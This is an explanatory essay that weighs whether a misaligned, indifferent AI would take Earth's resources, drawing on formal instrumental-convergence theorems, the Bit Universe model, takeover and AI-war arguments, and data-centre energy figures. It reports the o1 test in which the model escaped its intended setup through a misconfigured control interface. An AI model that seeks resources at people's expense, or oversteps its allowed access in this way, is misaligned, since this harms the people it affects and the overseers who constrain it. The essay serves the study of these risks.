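# Whether a misaligned AI would need the resources humans live on

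## The objection, and the quantities needed to judge it

People who argue that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction usually assume that a very capable AI would pursue some goal of its own on a large scale, and that people would die because the AI used the energy, land or matter they live on. They seldom assume that it would hate people. A common objection is that AI and people would not need the same resources. Machines run on electricity and are made largely of silicon and metal, while people need food, water, breathable air and a narrow range of temperatures. The Solar System also holds so much energy and material outside the Earth that, on this view, a machine civilisation would have little reason to use the one planet people can live on.

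*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) traces two prominent extinction claims of that year, the forecast *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to an older argument that AI will improve itself ever faster, become far more intelligent than humans, and be lethally misaligned. People who raise the resource objection grant, at least for the sake of argument, that the AI is powerful and does not share human goals, but ask why that should kill anyone.

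A misaligned AI has goals that differ from what its makers and the public want. The difference need not be dramatic. A system that maximises the output of some product would be misaligned if nobody had managed to teach it when to stop. Misalignment matters for questions about resources only if the system can act on a large scale.

An indifferent agent gives no weight to what happens to humans. The World Economic Forum's *Stephen Hawking* (2015) summarises answers in which the physicist attributed the danger of such an agent to its competence rather than malice, and compared humanity to an anthill in the way of a hydroelectric project. Objectors infer from this indifference that the agent has no motive to attack people, while their opponents infer that it has no motive to spare them.

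Instrumental convergence, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means. An AI built to prove theorems and an AI built to carve statues would both achieve more with more energy, matter and computers. The thesis is why people expect a misaligned AI to want resources even when they don't know its goal. It leaves open where the AI would get them, and the resource objection starts from that question.

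### Tipler and Schmidhuber

Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, made a strong version of the objection in *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015), writing that AIs "will leave the Earth, and never look back". He argued that humans can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around a small planet, while AIs will have the whole universe to expand into, so the two have nothing to fight over. He compared the Earth to the East African Rift Valley, where humans originated before almost all of them left.

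Tipler does not rest his case on resources alone. He also expects AIs to be "born" with a non-violent scientific attitude, and Tipler (2012), in *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity*, had already argued that an ethical system built into rationality itself would stop AIs from destroying humanity. He says that AIs may colonise the Moon and Mars or "take the planets apart", and he relies on their ethics to protect the Earth from the same treatment. A reader who doubts that rationality brings ethics with it is left with only his argument about where the resources are.

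Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist whose laboratory developed the LSTM, a widely used type of neural network, has made the resource case for longer and in more detail. His fullest statement comes from a question-and-answer session on Reddit in March 2015, reprinted in FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA*. He wrote that human interests are mainly confined to a thin film of biosphere "full of poisonous oxygen that makes many robots rust", while the rest of the Solar System suits robots but not people. He added that the asteroid belt has material for innumerable self-replicating factories and that the Earth gets less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He asked why advanced robots should care much for "our puny territory". He also argued that people take an interest in those they can compete or collaborate with, so very clever AIs will mostly concern themselves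 with other AIs. For the same reason, he thought other humans would remain the biggest threat to humans, because they want the same things.

Schmidhuber has hardly changed the argument since. In 2016 he predicted trillions of self-replicating factories in the asteroid belt by 2050 (Futurism, *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*). In 2017 he told a United Nations summit that AIs would realise that most resources are in space (TelecomTV, *Moonshot*). In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he again placed "almost all the matter and the energy" there.

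Schmidhuber (2022) later made the case considerably stronger. In *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, he wrote that most AIs will have to go where most of the physical resources are in order to make more and bigger AIs: "Those who don't won't have an impact." The argument no longer depends on what any particular AI likes. Some AIs might stay on Earth out of habit or curiosity, but those that left would multiply until the ones that stayed were a negligible share of the total.

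Schmidhuber's own statements also raise most of the difficulties with his argument. He observes that humans do not exterminate ants "except for the few that invade our homes", but that exception extends to every ant living where a human wants a home. In his 2017 Scientific American essay, *Falling Walls*, the factories go on to "transform the solar system", which includes the Earth. An earlier version of his selection argument is also less optimistic. In the interview *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (XiXiDu, 2011), he expected users to give AIs many goals "at least partially conflicting with those of humans", and physical resources to determine which goals spread. If competition for resources determines which AIs multiply, it favors those that move to the asteroids, but also those that use whatever is closest on the way. He introduced the 2015 version as something "we may hope",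 which seems about the right level of confidence.

### Different needs, abundance elsewhere, departure

People who raise the objection usually treat three claims as one, although each could be true while the others were false. The claims are that machines need different things from humans, that far more of what machines need lies beyond the Earth than on it, and that machines would therefore leave the Earth alone.

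The claim that an AI and humans have different needs is true of finished goods, since computers don't need bread. It is much less true of inputs, because making bread and running computers both require energy, land and water.

The claim that resources are abundant beyond Earth is overwhelmingly true of sunlight. Google is researching how to use it for computing in orbit through Project Suncatcher. In text that appears in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Google states that a solar panel in the right orbit can be up to eight times as productive as one on the ground and generate power nearly continuously. A writer at Centauri Dreams (2025), a site about interstellar flight, called the amount of material and energy in the Solar System astonishing and judged machines far better than people at exploiting it.

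Space has a less clear advantage in matter than Schmidhuber's example of the asteroid belt suggests. *On Eating the Sun* (2025) points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. The Sun outweighs the Earth about 330,000 times, but it is mostly hot hydrogen and helium. The Earth has about half the rock and metal in the inner Solar System, from Mercury out to Mars, so it would be the largest single deposit nearby for an agent that wanted a great deal of iron and silicon. The whole asteroid belt has only about 1/2,500 of the Earth's mass. Asteroids are attractive because their material is easy to reach and under almost no gravity.

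Abundant resources in space do not by themselves show that an AI would leave Earth, so that claim needs separate support. In *We Colonize The Sun First*, the economist Hanson (2020) notes that energy and raw materials have taken only a few percent of income, while the gains from clustering economic activity have been large for centuries. Industry has therefore stayed near other industry even when ore and sunshine were cheaper far away. Modest needs also reduce the incentive to expand into space. Ravi Kopparapu of NASA and his co-authors, whose paper Centauri Dreams described, imagined 30 billion people living well on solar power and found that they would use much less energy than the sunlight striking their planet. Kopparapu concluded that civilisations "may not feel compelled to expand all over the galaxy". An AI with similarly limited wants might never leave, while one with unlimited wants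 would leave but could also take Earth's resources. Starting an industry in space may also require a large one on the ground.

The same slogan is often used for a different argument, based on AI's dependence on humans rather than its distance from them. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote that "AI is not competing for resources with human beings." They argue that humans supply AI systems with energy, raw materials, chips and networks, so a superintelligence would see that it needed people much as people need oxygen-producing plants. They accept that if mining, shipping, power plants and chip factories all ran without people, an AI might come to regard humans as superfluous or a drain on resources. But they expect full automation to take a long time, with chances for people to intervene at each major step. This forecast about timing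 and human vigilance leaves open what would happen after full automation.

### Same input, same site, same surroundings

Resource overlap is the degree to which machine industry and human life draw on the same things, and it takes three forms.

Machines and people use the same input when both draw on one limited supply. A data centre and a hospital on the same grid share electricity, and a cooling tower and an irrigation canal may share a river. The objection that AI does not eat food covers only the last stage of this overlap, because food is itself a product of sunlight, soil, water and fertiliser. A solar farm on a former maize field uses no maize, but it makes electricity from the light that used to grow it. Machines sometimes use food crops too. More than a third of the American maize crop goes to making ethanol, mostly for car engines.

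Two groups can depend on the same resource without competing for it everywhere. *The Limits to AIs*, an essay that treats humans and AIs as rivals for sunlight, illustrates this with the treeline from ecology. Trees and grass both need light, but grass can also grow in places where trees cannot. Solar panels work poorly under persistent cloud and at high latitudes, so an "AI treeline" might leave such regions to people. However, people might not be able to feed themselves there, because crops need light too.

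Two users compete for a site when they need the same location for incompatible purposes. In Hawking's dam example, the engineers don't need anything the ants eat, but flooding the valley for a reservoir drowns the ants. Flat land near a river, a port or a power line suits both factories and towns, so machines and people could compete for it regardless of what the machines consume.

Two sides can share the same surroundings without using any of the same inputs or sites. An industry in an empty desert, burning fuel that no household uses, still releases heat and gases into an atmosphere that everyone shares. Richards and colleagues, who argue that intelligence does not decide extinctions, give a biological example. In the Late Devonian period, about 370 million years ago, plants diversified rapidly, and the resulting changes in the atmosphere are thought to have helped cause the loss of three-quarters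 of all species. This did not require the plants to compete with animals for resources. The plants' needs differed from those of their victims in nearly every respect, which weakens any inference that an AI would be safe because its needs differ from ours.

Schmidhuber cites rust as a reason for robots to leave, but it is equally a reason for robots that stay to prefer air with less oxygen, if they could arrange that using few enough resources.

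### The Sun's output and the human share

Schmidhuber's "less than a billionth" is easy to check. The Sun sends its light out almost equally in all directions. At the Earth's distance *d*, that light has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². The Earth, with radius *R*, blocks the light that would pass through a disc of area π*R*². The fraction it intercepts is therefore

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)²

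With *R* = 6.37 × 10^6 metres and *d* = 1.496 × 10^11 metres, *R* / 2*d* is 2.13 × 10^-5, and its square is 4.5 × 10^-10, or about one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky (2024) uses the same fraction in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* to argue against the objection, so both sides accept the number.

Multiplying the fraction by the Sun's total output, 3.8 × 10^26 watts, gives the intercepted sunlight in the table. The figures for energy use and photosynthesis are rounded annual averages.

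| Flow of energy | Watts | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun's total output | 3.8 × 10^26 | 1 |
| Sunlight the Earth intercepts | 1.7 × 10^17 | 4.5 × 10^-10 |
| Photosynthesis, net of the plants' own respiration | about 1.3 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^-13 |
| World energy use, all fuels and electricity | about 2 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^-14 |
| Metabolism of 8 billion people at 100 watts each | 8 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^-15 |

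The photosynthesis row gives the energy that plants and algae store in new growth, which is about 105 billion tonnes of carbon a year at some 39 kilojoules per gram of carbon. The 100 watts per person equal a diet of roughly 2,100 kilocalories a day. The larger numbers can be checked against the Project Suncatcher text, which puts the Sun's output at more than 100 trillion times humanity's electricity production. That implies electricity production of less than 3.8 × 10^12 watts, under a fifth of all energy use, which is about right.

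At first sight, the table favours the objectors. Human bodies together run on one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that strikes the Earth. Present industry also uses little energy by comparison. Discover's *Our Next Billion Years* cites the physicist Freeman Dyson's point that the sunlight on less than 0.5 percent of the Sahara would meet the world's energy needs. Yudkowsky himself notes that 800 gigawatts, the bottom row of the table, would keep every human body running if something wanted to do that.

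But the bottom row is a minimum, because it counts only the energy human bodies use and leaves out what it takes to feed them and keep them warm. People now depend on crops, which draw on the energy in the photosynthesis row. They also depend on rain, winds and unfrozen seas, which are maintained by all the sunlight Earth intercepts. The human share of the Sun's output is therefore 8 × 10^11 watts if one counts only human metabolism, or 1.7 × 10^17 watts if one counts all the sunlight reaching the planet that supports it.

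By the table's figures, an industry starting from the present 2 × 10^13 watts would have to double about thirteen times to use as much power as the Earth intercepts, and about thirty-one more times to use all the power the Sun gives off. Almost all of the abundance that Tipler and Schmidhuber appeal to comes from those later doublings. If machine industry went through the first thirteen on the Earth's surface, it would be growing where people live.

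## When an indifferent agent takes what is within reach

Whether machines would leave the Earth alone depends on what it takes to use resources as well as on where they are. Suppose a farmer owns a fertile field in a valley and a stony one on a hill. The farmer will plant the stony field too if its crop sells for more than the seed, fuel and labour cost. The valley's higher yield doesn't affect that decision unless having one tractor and a short planting season forces a choice between the fields, or the farmer can't sell or store more grain than the valley field produces.

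An indifferent agent has a reason to take the Earth's energy, matter or land, and no reason to hold back, if the gain to its plans outweighs the effort of taking them. This is true however rich the asteroid belt is. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, applies this test in *But why would the AI kill us?* He compares the energy in living things with the energy needed to extract it. He leaves the Sun's far greater output out of the comparison because the AI "can just harvest both".

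### A universe divided into regions

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned this reasoning into a small mathematical model. Their universe consists of *n* separate regions, such as the asteroid belt and the surface of the Earth. At each time step, region *i* is in some state *s*ᵢ, and the agent picks an action for each region. That action and the region's current state together determine its next state.

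The agent also has a pool of resources, which can include energy, metal, machines and technology. At each step it divides the pool among the regions, and what it puts into a region determines which actions it can take there. It then gets back more resources than it put in, fewer, or the same amount. Regions affect each other only through this pool.

The agent's utility is a number for how good the final state of the universe is by its own standards. It is a sum over regions:

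*U*(*s*) = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ)

The agent follows whichever feasible strategy makes this sum largest at the end. It is indifferent to region *i* if *U*ᵢ has the same value in every state, whether the region holds a forest, a city or a field of ash. Such an agent acts in the region only to increase the value it gets from other regions.

Let *R*ᵢ be the resources the agent puts into region *i* at some step, and *R*ᵢ′ the resources it gets back from that region one step later. An action is null if it yields nothing new, so that *R*ᵢ′ ⊆ *R*ᵢ. A null action can still do harm, as burning down a city for no return would. An action preserves resources if the agent gets back at least what it put in, so that *R*ᵢ′ ⊇ *R*ᵢ. A "cheap lunch" is a series of resource-preserving actions in one region, at least one of which is not null. It needs some resources to carry out, but the agent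 gets them all back and gains something extra. A "free lunch" needs no resources. A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's plan for the other regions if it uses only resources that the plan leaves idle.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the "cheap lunch" with solar panels, which take energy to make and later generate at least as much. Their formal definition is stricter, because it requires every action to return its inputs at once. A panel that takes two years to generate the energy used to make it would not qualify. The theorems therefore leave out ordinary investment, in which the agent must give something up and wait for the return.

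By Theorem 1, if an indifferent agent has an optimal strategy and a compatible cheap lunch exists in region *i*, then some optimal strategy includes a non-null action there. The agent loses nothing by taking the cheap lunch but may gain nothing either, so the theorem doesn't rule out optimal strategies that take only null actions in that region.

Theorem 2 gives a condition under which an indifferent agent has a reason to act in region *i*. Let *u* be the best score the agent can reach in all the other regions without drawing anything from region *i*, and let *v* be the score it can reach in those regions with the proceeds of a compatible cheap lunch in region *i*. If *v* > *u*, every optimal strategy of an indifferent agent includes a non-null action in region *i*. The proof is that region *i* contributes the same constant to the total whatever happens to it, so a strategy that takes nothing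 from it scores at most *u* plus the constant, while the strategy with the lunch scores *v* plus the constant.

Theorem 3 covers an agent that does care about the region. Let Δ*u*ᵢ be the largest difference that the state of region *i* can make to the agent's utility:

Δ*u*ᵢ = max |*U*ᵢ(*s*) − *U*ᵢ(*s*′)|

If *v* > *u* + Δ*u*ᵢ, every optimal strategy still includes a non-null action in region *i*. *Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'* calls this bound the "defection threshold". Suppose the agent can score *u* = 100 elsewhere without the region's resources and *v* = 103 with them. If the region's best and worst states differ in value to the agent by Δ*u*ᵢ = 2 points, it will take something, since 103 is more than 102. If they differ by 5 points, the condition fails and the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent will take resources, though it still might, for instance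 if doing so did little damage to what it valued there.

All three theorems have a modest conclusion, which a single non-null action satisfies. An agent that dug one useful tonne of ore out of Nevada and then left for good would satisfy it. For the agent to make the planet uninhabitable, digging would have to keep yielding more than it uses up, tonne after tonne. Benson-Tilsen and Soares get that stronger result only in a worked example.

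### The Bit Universe

In the example, called the Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits. A bit can be 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each step, the agent may burn one bit in each region, which permanently turns a 0 or 1 into an X and yields a unit of energy. In each region it may also use a unit of energy to flip one bit from 0 to 1 or back. Its score is the total number of 1s, with each region's count multiplied by a weight *w* for how much the agent cares about that region.

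In a simple example, there are two regions of four bits each. Region *a* is 0000 and has weight 1. Region *h*, where people live, is 1011 and has weight 0. If the agent leaves region *h* alone, it has to burn two of the zeros in region *a* to turn the other two into ones, for a score of 2. If it burns all four bits in region *h*, it has enough energy to turn region *a* into 1111, for a score of 4. It therefore burns region *h*, and what the arrangement 1011 meant to the people there doesn't affect its choice.

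Benson-Tilsen and Soares give their agent some interest in every region except *h*. Adding a second region of weight 0 to represent the asteroid belt directly tests the claim that there are more resources elsewhere. The table gives the best scores for different belt sizes and different numbers of zeros that the agent wants to turn into ones.

| Zeros the agent wants to change | Bits in the belt | Best score without region *h* | Best score with region *h* | Gain |
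|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 4,000,004 | 4,000,000 | 4,000,002 | 4,000,004 | 2 |

In the second row the objectors are right. The belt supplies all the energy the agent can use, so the agent gains nothing from region *h*, and the slightest drawback to going there would keep it away. In the last row the belt is a million times as large as region *h*. The gain from region *h* is a tiny fraction of the total, but it is still 2, because the amount of energy the agent can use has grown along with its supply. The size of the belt protects the people in region *h* only if the agent runs out of uses for energy before it runs out of energy from the belt.

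Giving region *h* some weight does not necessarily protect it. At a weight of 0.1, the agent still burns all four bits. At a weight of 2, it keeps the three ones and uses energy from region *a* to turn the 0 into a 1, so region *h* ends as 1111. People who valued 1011 lose it in both cases. Benson-Tilsen and Soares infer that an agent with values unlike ours would strip the human region or remake it.

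### Their answer to Tipler

Benson-Tilsen and Soares name Tipler among their opponents and write that their model gives "a clear answer" to him. Under that model, anyone who expects an indifferent AI to ignore humans has to argue that it would gain less from the resources of the human region than it would use up in taking them. Showing that more energy is available elsewhere isn't enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that sunlight may be easier to collect in the asteroid belt and computers easier to cool in space, but reply that the AI could use those places and strip the Earth as well.

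That conclusion is sound, and one hardly needs the mathematics to see it. They then make the factual claim that an agent would gain more from taking the Earth's resources than it would use up in taking them. They note that each square metre of land receives about 10^7 joules of sunlight a day, on top of the energy stored in living matter, and that humans have readily got more out of the planet than they put in. The model does not establish this claim, and the human record supports it less than it seems to. Humans had nowhere else to work, so farming and mining only had to be better than doing nothing. An agent with factories in space would also have to consider how much the same machines could produce there.

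### Seventy-seven dollars

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares works, makes the same point with money in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. An AI that used all of the Sun's light except the Earth's share would give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of that light. In Yudkowsky's example, Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury-goods group LVMH, has $170 billion. The same fraction of his wealth is about $77, but being that rich does not mean he will send that amount to a stranger.

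Yudkowsky presents the Arnault analogy as refuting only one step, the inference from the size of the Solar System to the safety of the Earth. He treats whether AIs will care about people, or find it worthwhile to trade with them, as separate questions. He does not suggest that Arnault never does any good, and he agrees that Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie "if he wanted to". Whether Arnault would buy it depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and very little on his $170 billion. By the same reasoning, an AI that cared about people could easily spare them, but its reason for doing so would be that it cared.

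The analogy is flawed, though, because Arnault would have to act to part with $77, while an AI that had not yet touched the Earth would have to act to acquire the planet. A closer comparison might be $77 lying on the far side of a busy road. Arnault could well walk past it, depending on how hard it was to cross. Yudkowsky partly allows for this when he says that not everyone will pick up a $20 bill from the street, but that somebody will always try to pick up a free billion. His analogy fits an AI that is already enclosing the Sun and would have to leave a gap on purpose, but the road is a better comparison for one whose machines are all working in the asteroid belt.

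Yudkowsky also identifies an "implicit lemma" behind the argument, that at least one superintelligence will want all the sunlight, rather than every one of them stopping at a few gigawatts. His simplest reason is that if an AI went off to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company that developed it would consider it a failure and build another. He also cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1, in which the server that the model was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control interface and used it to launch a copy of the server that printed the hidden text the model had been sent to find. This is good evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence, but much weaker evidence that it leads to wanting resources without limit, because the model was persisting at an assigned task with a definite end.

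### Using the Earth and space at once

In *Can the AI be satisfied*, an online resource for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares ask why people destroy chimpanzee habitat when humanity has so much other land. They answer that people can keep the land they have and take the chimpanzees' land too. Both species of chimpanzee are endangered, although many people try to protect them and hardly anyone wishes them harm. An AI would likewise be able to take both the Earth and the rest of the Solar System. Sparing people would require only a small part of its resources, but it would still need a reason to do so.

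*Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?* extends this argument to places where the agent does not live. Humans have few natural desires about what lies a hundred metres underground, yet they dig enormous mines because they want things made of metal. The same reasoning applies to Schmidhuber's rust, which makes the Earth a worse place for a robot to live but does not make the Earth's iron less useful.

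The chimpanzee comparison shows that abundant resources elsewhere give little protection, but it is less informative about a single AI with a single plan. Humanity as a whole has other land, but the farmers and loggers who clear a forest often do not, and no one allocates land for the whole species. This situation resembles a world of many competing AIs, where Earth might be the best site still open to some of them.

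### What the model leaves out

The walkthrough's author first wrote that the paper had proved the instrumental convergence hypothesis. A commenter objected that a toy model cannot prove a claim about the real world, and that the open questions were how far the result depends on the model's details and how closely the model resembles reality. The author agreed. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, similarly criticizes the model's discrete regions and its special rules for how resources grow.

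Tarsney explains the appeal of extra resources without relying on Benson-Tilsen and Soares's particular set-up. He describes an agent's situation by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. If one situation offers everything that another does, plus some room for improvement in every direction, an agent that maximises expected utility will almost certainly prefer it, whatever its goals. Tarsney suggests that more money, energy or computing power can improve a situation in this way. But his result covers only additions that close off no other options, and he notes that real choices nearly always involve trade-offs. Whether an agent would take the resources therefore depends on what it would lose by doing so, and the model treats most of those losses as zero.

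One of these is delay. Utility in the model depends only on the final state, so the agent loses nothing by waiting, even for a million years. This distorts the result in both directions. An impatient agent would ignore resources that were slow to pay off, but it would especially favor those closest to it, which for an AI built on Earth are the ones around us. A perfectly patient agent could leave the Earth until last, but it would still take it eventually. In a comment on Soares's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI's expansion by something more like a month than a year, a delay that wouldn't matter to the agent in the model.

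Later theorists have included impatience in their models but haven't settled how it affects the pursuit of resources. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that agents which discount the future tend to keep their options open. They also claimed that such agents accumulate resources at the expense of others, but Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that this is a conjecture with little argument behind it. The conjecture also covers only agents that barely discount the future.

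The model's treatment of effort also matters. Its agent can act in every region at every step, with no limit on its attention, and distance matters only if the modeller adds travel as a resource to acquire first. These assumptions build the "both at once" argument into the model. However, a "cheap lunch" may use only resources that the rest of the plan leaves idle, and a fast-growing industry leaves little idle. If a factory can copy itself in one year in the asteroid belt and in two years on Earth, a maximiser will send every new factory to the belt for as long as the belt has room. Richer deposits elsewhere can therefore protect the Earth for a time.

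That time might be short, since a million tonnes of machinery that doubled every year would use up the whole asteroid belt in about 41 years. The Moon and Mercury might come next because their gravity is weaker than the Earth's. For a kilogram to escape the Earth's gravity takes about 63 million joules, which is what one square metre of land receives from the Sun in six days, and in practice it would take several times more. This would make the Earth a low priority for mining material to use in space, but would not rule it out.

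The model's regions interact only through the resource pool, so waste heat and pollution cannot cross from one to another. This understates the danger to humans, because in the model an industry that takes nothing from people cannot harm them. The model overstates the danger in another way, because humans cannot fight back outside their own region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares could include local resistance in the resources needed to act there, but their model cannot represent an attack on the agent's factories elsewhere.

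Abundance elsewhere could help the objectors' case most when taking the Earth's resources risks provoking resistance. An agent that already controls the Sun's output has a great deal to lose. If it values power in proportion to the amount, the Earth's share of sunlight would add so little that a one in 2.2 billion chance of losing everything in the attempt would cancel the gain. Tarsney says more generally that near-absolute power will tempt most agents unless their prospects without it are already very good or the downsides of seeking it are very large. The objectors' case is much weaker for rock and metal, because the Earth has a much larger share of them.

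Leaving people alone could also be risky for the AI. Soares argues that humans who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that dismantling them would be easier than guarding against that forever. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the danger from humans to below one in a billion using less than a trillionth of its resources. If he is right, humans pose little danger to a very powerful AI whether it dismantles them or leaves them alone, and their resistance matters mainly for AIs that are not yet so far ahead.

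In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025), a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies a bargaining model from the study of war to conflict between humans and AIs of roughly human ability. Both sides lose something by fighting, so they can usually do better with some agreement. Wars start when they misjudge each other's strength or cannot trust each other's promises. Goldstein expects both problems to be especially likely between AIs and humans, so an AI might end up fighting a war even if it would lose more than it could gain from the Earth.

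The remaining case is an agent with limited goals. The agent in the model maximises perfectly and without effort, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit no real system could do. They mention "limited optimization" as one way to avoid the result. This corresponds to the second row of the table, where the belt covers everything the agent wants. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, had earlier suggested building systems whose demand for resources people could easily meet.

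Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such an AI would stay satisfied. If even one of its many goals could always be furthered with more resources, it would always have a use for more. Even an AI that wanted only to paint one car red could spend extra energy on checking the colour and defending the car against anyone with blue paint. This shows that the gain from further resources is never exactly zero, but the gain also has to exceed what the AI gives up to get them. A billionth check on the car's colour is worth almost nothing, so a trip to Earth for the resources would be worthwhile only if the AI gave up even less to make it. Their stronger point is that an easily satisfied AI would still begin on Earth, and might ruin it while pursuing its modest goal because that goal gave it no reason to take care.

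Thorstad criticizes these theorems on other grounds in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He accepts that an agent with no concern for people would treat them badly, much as he treats the coffee beans he grinds every morning, but he denies that this tells us anything about AIs in general. The model does not determine how much weight the agent gives the human region. The designers presumably set that weight, and they could make it large. They could also cap the agent's utility or tell it to ignore any action that people would probably judge catastrophic.

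People who raise the resource objection can't make much use of the point about weights, because they grant that the AI does not share human goals and claim that people would be safe anyway. They can use another of Thorstad's points, that it takes more to show that an agent will pursue something to a catastrophic degree than to show that it will pursue it at all. The theorems have a single non-null action, so they show only that the agent will take something. Limits on its goals could stop it before it caused a catastrophe, even if it cared nothing for people.

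In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that limits of this kind would be unstable. The least tiring way for a lazy agent to finish a job might be to build a harder-working machine to do it. They also expect training for laziness to produce only a "surface patch" that would fail as the system became capable of, say, curing cancer. They support this prediction about training with analogies and general experience of the problem rather than an experiment.

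## What AI hardware consumes today and who else needs it

No AI yet runs its own industry. Companies own today's data centres, the buildings where AI models are trained and run, and they buy electricity, water, land and chips in the same markets as everyone else. We can learn little from their behaviour about what a misaligned AI would do. But the hardware would need much the same physical resources whoever controlled it, so what it uses now is a fair test of the claim that machines and people need different things.

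### One data centre, from the power line to the outside air

Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin is among the largest data centres. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) puts its capacity at 3.33 gigawatts and assumes that it will run at 90 percent of that on average. It would then use about 26 terawatt-hours of electricity a year (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours), enough for 3.3 million Wisconsin homes, which is more than the state has. The 90 percent may be too high. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, estimates that data centres use only around half of the grid capacity they ask for. At that rate, Fairwater would use the same amount of electricity as 1.8 million homes.

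Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, which the building has to remove continuously. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes a common way to do this. Air or liquid carries the heat away from the servers, and a second loop of liquid takes it to a chiller, which works like a refrigerator. A third loop carries the heat outdoors to a cooling tower, where warm water falls through a stream of air and some of the water evaporates.

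Evaporating a litre of water removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat. If Fairwater averaged 3 gigawatts and shed all its heat by evaporation, it would lose about 108 million litres a day. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026), a Pacific Institute brief, collected figures for 65 data centres, and the highest intake was about 15 million litres a day. Fairwater would need about seven times as much, which few towns could supply.

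The same site could also run on almost no water. A "dry" cooler blows outside air over pipes of hot coolant, as a car radiator does, and the coolant goes round again. Masanet calculates that if the chips can run on coolant at 45°C, the outside air can be as warm as 40°C, and most climates stay within that limit most of the time. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) points out that dry cooling usually needs more electricity. Hardware that tolerates warm coolant avoids much of this extra electricity use because it needs a chiller only on the hottest days. This is a good example for the objectors, since chips' tolerance of temperatures that people can't bear lets their owners leave the water to others.

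AI chips must be replaced regularly; Smith and colleagues assume that AI processors last five years on average. The chips are also being packed more closely together. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects that by 2027 a server rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

A modern AI data centre takes up 500 to 800 acres, according to *Rural Americans are Concerned About the Impact of Data Centers* (White, Low and colleagues, 2026). The average American farm has 469 acres. Amazon's Project Rainier in northern Indiana, which *Balancing act* (AgriNews, 2026) describes as one of the largest AI data centres in operation, occupies 1,200 acres.

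### Electricity and its price

The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027* (IEA, 2026) puts the world's total consumption that year at 28,600 terawatt-hours, so data centres used 1.7 percent of it. Their average power draw was 55 gigawatts, which is about 0.3 percent of humanity's energy use in all forms and equal to about 7 percent of the power that human bodies run on. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or around 3 percent of world electricity.

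These totals include data centres' work other than AI, such as storing photographs and processing payments. Energy use at AI-focused sites rose 50 percent in 2025, compared with 17 percent at all data centres. Use rose even though the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. People found new uses, such as generating video or having AI agents carry out long tasks, that can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

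Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres in the United States, which has more of them than any other country, used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the country's electricity. Their central projection for 2030 is 11.8 percent, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3, and AI servers would use more than half of that electricity. Another estimate, in E&E News' *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%*, is 6 percent for 2025. On Smith and colleagues' central projection, data centres would account for only a third of the growth in American electricity demand from 2024 to 2030. Worldwide, industry, household appliances and commercial buildings were still the main causes of growth in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026).

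The clearest evidence that data centres change what others pay comes from PJM, which runs the power grid in 13 states, mostly in the eastern United States. In its capacity auctions, PJM pays power plants in advance to be available in a later year. PJM (2026) reported that the July 2026 auction ended at the highest price regulators allow, $325 per megawatt per day. For some 138,000 megawatts over a year, that is $16.4 billion. Joseph Bowring, president of Monitoring Analytics, the grid's independent market monitor, told Utility Dive that data centres were responsible for $6.3 billion of this, or 38 percent. He attributed $29.4 billion of the total for the last four auctions to them, or 46 percent.

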